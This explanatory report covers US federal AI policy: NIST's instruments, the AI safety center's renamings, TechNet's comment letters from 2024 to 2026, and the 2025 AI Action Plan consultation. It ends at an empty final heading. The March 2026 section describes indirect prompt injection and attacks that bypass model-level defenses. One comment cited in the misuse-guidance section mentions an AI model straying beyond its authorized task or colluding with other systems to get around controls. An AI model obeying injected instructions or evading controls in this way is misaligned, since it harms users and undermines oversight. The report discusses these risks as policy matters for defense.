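# Public–private collaboration in US federal AI policy and AI safety research

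## How federal agencies and AI companies work together

No general US federal law requires companies to have AI models tested before selling them. Federal agencies that want to know what a new model can do, or want companies to build models more carefully, therefore need the companies' cooperation. Agencies invite written comments on draft guidance, sign joint research contracts, run a research consortium and make voluntary agreements to test models, sometimes before public release (pre-deployment evaluation). Much of this work belongs to AI safety science, which measures what AI systems can do, how they fail and whether safeguards work.

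The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the central agency in this collaboration. NIST is a measurement agency that runs time services, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and publishes cybersecurity guidance. In AI, it does research, tests systems and writes guidelines. Jacob Taylor, then a senior adviser at NIST, described the agency's job as "helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products" in remarks published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023).

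NIST has no regulatory power over AI products. Unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer supplies trial data, NIST cannot license a model, fine its developer or delay a release. It helps write voluntary standards, which are agreed technical practices that no law requires a company to follow. A standard can still become binding if another agency or a large customer writes it into a contract.

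NIST's lack of power matters most when it needs access to a model. A frontier model, one at or near the most capable level at a given time, is usually kept on its developer's own computers. NIST can pay to use the model once it is on sale, but by then a warning is less useful than it would have been before release, and NIST gets only the public version, with safeguards on. To test the model earlier or without its safeguards, NIST needs the developer's consent. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model run) for anyone to download. NIST can therefore examine some foreign models more freely than the leading American ones. It has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

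### Requests for comment

A request for comment is a public notice in which an agency asks anyone to respond in writing to questions or a draft. It doesn't involve a signed agreement. In December 2026, for instance, NIST was accepting comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it. The deadline was February 22, 2027. Companies respond to such notices themselves or through trade associations, which they fund to represent them to government. Companies contribute technical knowledge and objections, and get a chance to influence the text while it is still a draft.

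Agencies generally publish the comments they receive, so companies leave out information they want to protect. Public comment is therefore probably better for collecting opinions about testing than for collecting test results. A company that ignores the notice loses only the chance to comment.

NIST also has few obligations when it issues voluntary guidance. It may adopt a comment word for word or drop it without explanation, and readers can find out which happened by comparing the draft with the final text. By contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a regulator making a binding rule to consider the comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the regulator failed to address a serious objection.

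The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, came out of this process. Congress had ordered a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST put out a request for information in July 2021, followed it with a concept paper, workshops and two full drafts, and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. The result is a guide for organizations that build or use AI, with the work arranged under four headings:

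- **Govern:** assign responsibility and set policy.
- **Map:** establish where the organization will use a system and what could go wrong there.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about them.

The framework advises stopping development where catastrophic risks are present, but it sets no numerical threshold for doing so and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. This looseness is not due only to industry's comments, because Congress had asked for a voluntary framework from the start.

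### Cooperative research and development agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside parties do research together. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s to move inventions from federal laboratories into American industry, and much of the governing statute, section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, still concerns patents and licenses. NIST now also uses CRADAs for AI measurement.

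A federal agency may let the director of one of its laboratories sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a company, a university, a foundation, a state government or another federal agency. The head of the laboratory's agency can reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes. Directors must give special consideration to small firms, and preference to US-based firms that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States.

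Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay federal funds to a non-federal partner. The partner may contribute any of these as well as money. According to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), an explanatory page that the agency has since updated, a partner's money can cover NIST's side of a project "in whole or in part". The bar on federal payments keeps a CRADA from becoming a disguised grant or purchase. However, the arrangement favors partners who can afford to work unpaid, and a company could finance the public scientists who study its field. To address the latter concern, NIST requires that a CRADA create no conflict of interest for the agency or its project staff.

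Confidentiality depends on where the information came from. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a company brings into the project, and the statute sets no end date for that protection. A laboratory may withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend that period to 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market; the statute gives nuclear technology as an example.

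If a developer describes the design of an unreleased model to NIST, that description stays secret. It is less clear whether the score from a joint test is protected. A company could argue that a bad score is confidential commercial information, and NIST could then choose to withhold it for up to five years. That is a long time in AI. A result withheld in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT became widely known, could stay secret until December 2026.

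NIST's template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) sets the day-to-day rules. The company marks what is proprietary, and NIST may use it only for the agreed research plan. Before either side publishes results, the other has 30 days to check the text for proprietary or patentable information included by mistake. As written, this review gives neither side the right to veto a conclusion. The confidentiality terms also do not override the law protecting federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The parties can change any of these terms in an appendix, so the agreement a particular company signed may differ from the template.

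Either side can end the contract on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. If a dispute reaches the signatories and they cannot settle it, either side can end the contract immediately. NIST must then return or destroy the material that the company provided, unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing. These terms are ordinary for a patent project, but in a safety evaluation they mean that a developer who dislikes the direction of the work could end it within a month.

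### The consortium

The NIST consortium is a group of companies, universities and other organizations that work with the agency on methods for measuring AI. NIST called for its first members in November 2023 and relaunched it with broader aims in May 2026. Legally, the consortium is a set of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), one between NIST and each member. An organization sends a letter of interest, NIST vets it, and then the two sign. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* state that individuals cannot join on their own and that the agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally.

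NIST expects consortium members to contribute expertise, along with models, data or products, infrastructure, and space for workshops. In return, members help shape the methods that others may later use to evaluate their systems. NIST does not treat the letter of interest as proprietary, so applicants should leave confidential information out of it. Only members receive the complete list of the consortium's activities.

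Members also accept limits on what they say in public. The amended contract contains a short approved statement about the consortium, and members may not go beyond it. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. The approved statement includes a declaration that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so the limits are presumably meant to stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval. The limits also mean that outsiders hear little from members about how the work is going.

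The template's 30-day exit is a rough guide to what a departing member faces, although the consortium has its own version of the contract. At the relaunch, NIST (2026) told existing members that they did not need to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. When a member leaves, NIST loses that member's staff and data, while the other members carry on.

### Voluntary testing agreements

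A small center within NIST tests individual AI models, which it gets access to through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The developer provides access to a model, which may be unreleased. The center provides testers and shares their findings. It can also draw on the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, which know things about weapons that no AI company could lawfully learn on its own. Access to this expertise gives developers a reason to sign an agreement, apart from any wish to be on good terms with the government.

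If a testing agreement is a CRADA, the confidentiality rules of section 3710a apply. With or without a CRADA, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. A developer that withdraws breaks no federal testing law and can still release its model. It may lose reputation or political goodwill, but NIST cannot penalize it and loses access to the model. A single refusal does more damage to this instrument than to the other three, because no other company can supply the missing model.

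### From the 2023 commitments to the center's third name

The political setting for these instruments has changed several times in little more than three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| October 30, 2023 | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), within NIST |
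| January 20, 2025 | President Donald Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| June 3, 2025 | The Commerce Department turns AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which leads to a new testing framework |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

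In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. They also promised, among other things, to share information about risks and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They did not promise to let the government do the testing, and the commitments included no means of enforcement.

Executive Order 14110 went further. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where an existing law allows. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. This was the closest the federal government had come to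 compulsory testing, but developers only had to report on tests and did not have to hand over their models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, though the NIST center survived.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had never had the power to limit anyone, so the complaint fits it poorly. Observers at the time saw more continuity than Lutnick's language suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as "more or less the same", and Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, read the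 change as the old core mission under a new name.

When the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it stayed inside NIST and continued to draft guidelines, make voluntary agreements and evaluate models. Its mission now is to focus evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", wording that leaves less room for speculative or social harms. Much of its work now concerns foreign systems, with instructions to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This role is in tension with its testing work, since the center examines American companies' models while defending those companies' interests abroad.

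The 2026 renaming changed much less. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a particular NIST laboratory. The law did not change either. The attorney Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that "super intelligence" in Trump's order covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that agencies need not rewrite existing contracts. Outside government, the term usually means an intellect beyond the best human minds, so readers of a federal document can easily mistake it for a claim about what the technology can do. Usage remains mixed. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in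 December 2026, and NIST's own consortium still had "AI" in its name.

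## TechNet's comments on NIST drafts, 2024 to 2026

TechNet is a technology trade association based in Washington, D.C. Between February 2024 and March 2026, it responded to at least five NIST requests for comment on AI and also wrote to the White House about the 2025 AI Action Plan. In one case, both the draft TechNet criticized and the next draft are public, so readers can check whether NIST made the change TechNet requested.

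### Members, money and positions

TechNet's October 2025 handout, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the membership as 100 companies with five million employees. AI developers appear to be a minority. Members such as Shopify, StubHub, Strava and the College Board are more likely to use another company's model in their products than to train a frontier model. According to TechNet's *Member Announcements*, OpenAI joined together with Scale AI, which supplies training data. Anthropic joined in a later group, followed by Cohere and ElevenLabs, and then Liquid AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sat on the board in 2023.

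TechNet represents both developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use them in products or services. This mix matters because the two groups want different things. If a chatbot on a shopping site helps a fraudster, for example, the developer and the site would each prefer that the other be held responsible.

TechNet promises in *Benefits of Membership* to lobby for "member-endorsed positions". Its Federal Public Policy Committee meets monthly to discuss priority legislation and hear from a guest from Congress or the administration. The page doesn't describe a voting rule or a procedure for settling disagreements. Because TechNet needs its members' endorsement, it probably avoids positions that a large member strongly opposes, and its letters do tend to be vague where members' interests differ.

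TechNet's income more than tripled from $4.3 million in 2020 to $13.7 million in 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Technology Network*. Program services, where trade associations normally report dues and event fees, supplied 97.8 percent of the 2023 income, and donations supplied none.

TechNet's spending on federal lobbying is modest by industry standards. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts it at $440,000 for April to June 2026. In the same three months OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, $5.3 million. TechNet's federal political action committee, which supports candidates, spent $45,466 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac*. These sums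 are of little use in assessing the letters to NIST, because federal lobbying law does not treat a written answer to a published request for comment as a lobbying contact.

### February 2024: the jobs in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST several tasks, including writing guidelines for generative AI and for red-teaming, reducing the risks of AI-generated content, and planning American work on international standards. NIST began by asking the public how to carry them out, so TechNet had no draft to respond to and set out general positions.

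TechNet (2024) noted that discrimination in hiring or lending is illegal whether a person or software makes the decision, and that four federal agencies had already announced that their powers covered automated systems. The association asked NIST to keep any new guidance within existing law and to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, using the same open drafting process. It also asked for precise definitions of practices such as red-teaming, in line with the international standards bodies. It complained that the Biden White House and NIST had published different definitions of AI, and recommended that everyone adopt the one the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in November 2023.

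TechNet called it "crucial" to differentiate the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but did not propose how to divide them. It also asked NIST to consider how its policies would affect small and mid-size businesses.

The letter was firmer on audits. TechNet considered it premature to require independent third-party audits because, without agreed technical standards, auditors could produce inaccurate reports and expose trade secrets. The worry about accuracy had some basis, because the NIST center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, conceded that July that methods for evaluating safeguards were "nascent". The trade-secret worry is weaker, since auditors in other industries handle confidential material under contract. NIST could not order audits, so TechNet was presumably writing for Congress, the states and the agencies that borrow NIST's wording.

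### May 2024: global standards

NIST next requested comments on NIST AI 100-5, a draft plan for US participation in developing international AI standards. In it, NIST listed priority topics, praised industry-led standards, and favored performance-based standards, which specify a result and leave the method open. NIST also discussed social considerations that might enter international agreements.

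TechNet (2024) approved of most of this but objected to the social considerations, which it feared would distract from "consistent and unbiased evaluation methods". It argued that standards should rest on scientific evidence, not policy preferences. It also asked NIST to work with the new AI safety institutes abroad to align looser frameworks and best-practice guides across countries. Otherwise, American companies could face different expectations in each market.

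The demand for evidence is hard to apply. An experiment can measure how often a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but it can't determine what rate is acceptable, because that choice is a policy preference. TechNet also expressed a policy preference when its president, Linda Moore, asked in the press release accompanying the letter that global standards "remain voluntary".

In the same release, TechNet encouraged the government to keep "working with the private sector on AI policy and collaborative scientific research". Together, the release and the letter amounted to two requests, one considerably more important than the other.

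TechNet wanted the US government to involve companies when it prepares for bilateral talks with other governments. Some discussions of standards take place in meetings that only governments attend. TechNet argued that companies would be affected by the results and would be more likely to be able to support them if consulted throughout. This would have given companies some influence over negotiations they did not attend.

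TechNet mostly endorsed existing research efforts. Several of its members belonged to NIST's consortium, which then had more than 200 organizations, and TechNet pointed out that the cost of frontier models had concentrated expertise and computing power in private companies. That is a fair description of NIST's problem, but TechNet did not propose a specific project or offer money or access to models.

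### Misuse risk: NIST AI 800-1

In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST published the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its guidance on the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The draft covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of misuse include developing chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer networks and generating images of child sexual abuse. It does not cover bias or factual errors.

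The guidance has seven objectives, which follow a model from planning to use: anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about these steps. For each objective, the guidance lists practices, along with documents that could show whether a company had followed them.

In the early steps, a developer writes a set of threat profiles, each specifying a type of attacker, a harmful task and the capability that would help. For each profile, it estimates how much damage a successful attacker could do with the model, compared with the tools the attacker already has. Before training begins, it forecasts the new model's capabilities from those of similar existing models. It then decides what level of risk would be unacceptable for each profile, taking the model's benefits into account. If the risk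 might reach that level before the safeguards are ready, the developer plans to change how it develops or releases the model.

All of this was for the company that first builds the model. The center wrote that downstream developers, deployers, outside evaluators and government agencies also had important roles but "are not the focus of this document".

NIST (2024) took comments on the draft until September 9. In a statement about its comment, TechNet repeated its February position. Moore said that developers, deployers and users all play crucial roles in safety, and that the guidance "falls short in clarifying these responsibilities". The statement is undated, and her complaint could apply to either draft, though it fits the first much better than the second.

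#### What happened to the request

The center released its second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) adds a Section 3 on managing misuse throughout the AI supply chain. The section assigns roles to computing providers, model-hosting platforms, companies that adapt or deploy models, app stores and other distributors, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies, and the public.

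| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Initial developers | Initial developers |
| Deployers | An important role, but outside the document's focus | Should manage the risks specific to their own deployment, starting from information the developer shares |
| Other actors | Named briefly and encouraged to cooperate | A short paragraph of suggested steps for each group |
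| Who answers for a particular harm | Not settled | Not settled |

NIST adopted about half of what TechNet wanted. It added a description of deployers' role and pointed them to the objectives most relevant to them, on managing risk before release and monitoring misuse after it. But most of the suggestions are things these groups "can" do, and the center still described the groups as outside its primary focus. Section 3 offers little guidance on whether a developer or a deployer should have caught a particular misuse.

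TechNet cannot be shown to have caused the change. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a rival trade group, describe a September 9, 2024 submission that also asked for guidance covering everyone in the supply chain, including deployers. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, has written that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded supply-chain guidance and reported several changes in line with the group's earlier feedback. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society, but did not match any change to a comment.

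The center might also have made the change without being asked, since its first draft already encouraged everyone in the supply chain to share information and collaborate. The evidence shows at most that several organizations asked for the kind of change NIST was already willing to make. A public list of the requests NIST accepted and rejected, with reasons, would be much better evidence of whether the comments caused the change.

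#### Two other comments on the same guidance

Harvard's GETTING-Plurality Research Network, which studies technology and democracy, raised a different concern about the first draft. Its *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance* praised the principle that developers should deal with risks before release, but objected that each developer would set its own threshold for unacceptable risk. The network argued that market pressure would lead many companies to underrate dangers to the public. It wanted NIST to define acceptable thresholds further, and developers to publish their criteria for releasing a model well in advance, including "tripwires" that would block or reverse a release. It also asked for rapid reporting of misuse to the authorities and earlier protection for employees who raise concerns.

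The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank, commented on the second draft in March 2025. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), it preferred a seven-stage lifecycle, from data collection to maintenance, to the looser OECD model that NIST had used, because distinct stages make it easier to apply a safeguard at the right point. It drafted a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would study misuse they had failed to detect and responses that had not worked, then update their methods. It also asked NIST to treat an AI model itself as a possible insider threat, in case an autonomous system strayed beyond its authorized task or colluded with other systems to get around controls.

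The clearer roles TechNet wanted would help companies know what others expect of them, but they would not stop a developer from choosing a generous threshold, which was the Harvard network's main concern. The second draft kept that discretion by letting organizations meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". IST's Practice 6.6 would keep it too, but would produce evidence of whether a company's safeguards had worked. IST also tried to persuade companies that good practice benefits them through lower legal risk, easier recruitment and a better chance at government contracts. That is plausible for some companies, but it would not persuade a developer that expects to gain more by releasing first.

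NIST acted on some points that critics outside industry had raised. The Harvard network had asked about open models, where protecting the weights from theft makes little sense. The second draft addressed these models, as the AI Alliance would also have wanted. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that belonged to the consortium, called the new version a "marked improvement" (CDT, 2025).

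### September 2025: a standard for testing

By September 2025 NIST was working on a more general text, a "zero draft" for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A zero draft is an early text that NIST prepares as a starting point for a standards organization. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. NIST proposed a high-level framework to help organizations choose suitable tests, with a catalog of methods in an appendix.

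TechNet (2025) welcomed NIST's decision not to prescribe methods but asked for substantial additions. Its largest request concerned red-teaming. NIST had put most adversarial methods in the appendix, and TechNet wanted them in the main text as a core step for high-risk systems "rather than optional". TechNet suggested, for example, training a simulated environment to defeat an autonomous system while the system learns to resist, which would expose unanticipated weaknesses that a fixed list of tests might miss. It also recommended "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders can fix problems as the attackers find them.

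TechNet also asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics for properties such as robustness, fairness and privacy, so that buyers could compare systems. It wanted a severity scale for AI flaws modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. It proposed a "chain of custody" documenting each model's origin, training data, architecture and components, because a poisoned dataset can compromise a model before anyone tests it. And it asked for monitoring after release and a section on AI agents.

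TechNet's suggestions would give a company following the standard more to test and document, which one would not expect from an association that only wanted less work for its members. The added work would be harder for small firms, which would have to buy the expertise or claim that their systems are not high-risk, than for large developers, which already have red teams and can handle the paperwork. Companies that sell testing or security tools would gain customers. TechNet softened its suggestions by describing the metrics library as a list to choose from, and the standard would be voluntary.

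### March 2026: securing AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a database. In January 2026 the NIST center, by then known as CAISI, asked for comments on how to secure such systems, without providing a draft. CAISI (2026) requested concrete examples and case studies, which might inform its evaluations and technical guidelines. NIST described the planned guidelines as voluntary. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive replies.

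TechNet (2026) sent 14 pages. Its starting point was that a chatbot's bad output usually does harm by misleading a reader, whereas an agent can turn a bad output directly into an action. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as orders. TechNet asked for guidance that puts protection in several places:

- **The model:** training and instructions that make it refuse high-risk actions.
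- **The tools:** permissions that give the agent only the access it needs.
- **The surroundings:** isolation from other systems, activity logs and a way to shut the agent down.

The case for protection outside the model is strong. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research organizations cited attacks that got past model-level defenses more than 90 percent of the time, and that several companies wanted at least one fixed barrier that does not depend on the model's behavior.

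TechNet gave much of its attention to how AI agents identify themselves. A bank or online shop that receives a request from an agent needs to know who deployed the agent, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do. Investigators need the same information when an agent causes harm while staying within its permissions. TechNet proposed that agents voluntarily present credentials based on open standards, and it warned against "pay to play" schemes in which costly certificates or private registries would shut out startups and open-source projects.

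The passages on commerce read like a compromise between TechNet's members. TechNet wanted agents protected from being blocked by default and from intermediaries that charge for access, but it also wanted respect for "merchant consent". Companies that build shopping agents would care most about the protection against blocking, while retailers would care most about consent. TechNet did not explain which should prevail when a merchant does not want agents on its site.

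As in its earlier letters, TechNet preferred guidance that defines outcomes. It cited aviation, where it said regulators had moved from uniform restrictions to requirements that vary with risk and demonstrated safety. For agents, suitable measures might include resistance to prompt injection or the time it takes to notice abnormal behavior. Defining outcomes is attractive in a field where specific techniques become outdated quickly, but it works only if someone can measure those outcomes, and TechNet itself called evaluation one of the most "underdeveloped areas in agent security". Until better measures exist, a company could claim to meet such guidance while giving outsiders little to check.

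That gap may explain why the letter includes a research agenda, while the 2024 letter on global standards had only a single sentence on "collaborative scientific research". TechNet asked the government to prioritize work on prompt injection, tool permissions, agent benchmarks, monitoring, cascading failures, supply chains and how people supervise agents. It also asked for investment in large simulation environments and suggested that developers and deployers share anonymized data on how people use agents, though no company made a commitment in the letter.

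In its comments to NIST, TechNet requested regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. NIST has no rules over AI products to relax, so the request was better suited to Congress, which could create such a program. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet as a supporter of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would create one.

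### What recurs and what changed

Throughout its letters, TechNet favored voluntary, flexible guidance, changing only the vocabulary. It also consistently wanted international consistency, from the OECD definition in February 2024 to common rules for agents' identities in March 2026. In 2024 it argued that evidence should come before rules mainly to explain why mandates should wait. The argument became more useful in 2025 and 2026, when TechNet also described the measurements it wanted.

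In 2026, TechNet again asked NIST to separate the duties of developers and deployers. This time it proposed a principle for doing so, that responsibility in transactions carried out by AI agents should follow operational control at each stage. NIST has moved in the same direction. In a May 2026 discussion essay on its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, NIST (2026) reported that commenters wanted to know how the profile applied to developers, deployers and users. NIST wrote that separating these roles makes explicit who owns the risk that comes from the model.

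TechNet's political language changed with the administration. In 2024 it looked forward to working with President Biden's officials, and in September 2025 it hoped to advance "America's global AI dominance". Its technical requests changed less. The 2025 letter still asked for measures of fairness and privacy, three months after the Commerce Department had directed the NIST center toward cybersecurity and weapons.

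### Whom the comments serve

The best argument for letters like these is that companies know things NIST needs to know. Few people outside industry have run thousands of agents and seen which permissions cause trouble. But useful advice from companies often serves their own interests too. Abbate and Lekas warned that publishing detailed descriptions of a model's safeguards could help attackers. That is a real risk, but withholding the descriptions would also spare developers some unwelcome disclosure. NIST can ask security researchers whether the risk justifies withholding the information, but it has no comparable way to check a claim that a mandate would be "premature".

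TechNet also represents smaller companies that could hardly afford to lobby alone. Its objection to costly certification makes much the same point as the warning that agent standards would lock out small firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam undersell TechNet when they write that only ACT, an association of app developers, raised that danger directly. But TechNet's large members are also represented elsewhere. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent NIST their own letter in the 2026 consultation, and at least eleven trade associations replied as well. A small member may be represented only by TechNet's letter, which also represents the biggest companies in the field.

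Companies with the most to gain also have good reason to get involved early. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary frameworks tend not to stay voluntary in practice, because agencies write them into contracts, courts can use them to judge whether a company was careful, and insurers can ask about them. A sentence that a company gets into a NIST draft may eventually bind its competitors. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, for example, every other company would have to build around it.

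Wallsten and Oh Lam nevertheless consider regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with, unlikely for now, because the replies came from many kinds of company and no layer of the agent business is concentrated enough for its companies to dictate the result. This argument is fairly convincing for agent security, but much less so for guidance such as NIST AI 800-1, which is mainly for the few companies that build the most capable models. Those companies share an interest in controlling their own risk thresholds and have few commercial rivals with a reason to argue against them. The opposing case on that question came from groups such as the Harvard network, which doesn't sell products or have its own model to test.

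## The 2025 AI Action Plan: industry requests and the final text

The White House published America's AI Action Plan, an advisory policy document, on July 23, 2025. The law firm Akin Gump counted over 100 directives to federal agencies in the plan (*White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). Some concern testing AI models and studying how they work. TechNet, the leading AI developers, universities and civil society groups sent the White House their requests beforehand, so readers can compare these with the final text.

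### The consultation

President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work. On February 6 the office that coordinates federal computing research published a request for comment on OSTP's behalf, with a deadline of March 15.

In a Federal Register notice (2025), the administration asked the public which priority actions the plan should include. It also stated the plan's purpose, which was to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Commenters therefore knew which way the administration was leaning, and some chose their words accordingly. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that the word "safety" appeared once in Google's submission and never in Meta's. It also reported only one use in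 OpenAI's, where the word appears at least three times. Platformer was right that Anthropic presented AI risks mainly as a matter of national security.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the 10,068 responses the government published. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313, or about 93 percent. Most of these were very short and negative, and about 95 percent concerned AI and copyright. IFP also identified 721 submissions from organizations and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of the recommendations that named a responsible agency, about 8 percent named NIST or the NIST center.

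### What the commenters wanted

In March 2025 the future of the NIST center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was uncertain. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve it and build on its testing agreements. OpenAI (2025) suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" to the government, through which companies would also receive classified information about threats. TechNet (2025) praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and asked for more federal work on measurement, but did not mention the center by name. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, wanted the center to keep the White House informed about new risks and to evaluate foreign models, and considered it technically equipped for both.

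The companies disagreed more about testing for national security risks. Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks of this kind. The government would first need the means to gather that evidence, including classified computing facilities and specialist staff. To support its case, Anthropic cited its own findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had become better at some aspects of biological weapons development, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

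OpenAI wanted cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Google supported publishing technical reports and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), provided companies did not have to reveal trade secrets.

TechNet also wanted testing to be voluntary, but asked the government to reward it. It suggested tax credits, deductions or grants for companies that took part in safety testing or invested in safety research, and preference in government contracting for companies with existing testing agreements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements with the NIST center at the time, so the preference would have given these two TechNet members an advantage over the rest until others could sign.

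OpenAI and TechNet proposed that companies share knowledge and access with the federal government in return for protection from state AI rules. OpenAI pointed to 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and acknowledged that overriding state law, known as preemption, would require an act of Congress. TechNet requested a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models until national standards were adopted. Google also supported preemption for frontier models.

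The trade would have favored the companies. Unless Congress made the federal block on state rules conditional on continued testing, a company could have left the voluntary testing arrangement and kept the protection until Congress changed the law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took a more favorable view of the states, noting that their legislatures had begun to address fairness. Anthropic took a position between the two. In *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, published when the plan came out, it preferred a single national standard but called a ten-year moratorium on state laws "too blunt an instrument" and opposed stopping states from legislating if the federal government failed to act.

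Public funding of research caused much less disagreement. TechNet wanted funding for NIST's laboratories, the Energy Department's Office of Science, and computing power and data for academic researchers. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Google had called for federal and local investment in AI and for partnerships with the national laboratories. As an example of such a partnership, OpenAI cited a recent event where 1,500 scientists from the laboratories used its tools. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Stanford HAI (2025), and two other Stanford groups submitted a joint response whose four priorities included scientific innovation and evidence-based policy.

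In a more specific proposal, the Federation of American Scientists had called for research agreements between the government and AI companies to attack critical systems in search of weaknesses and to study interpretability, the effort to explain why a model produces a particular output.

### What the White House adopted

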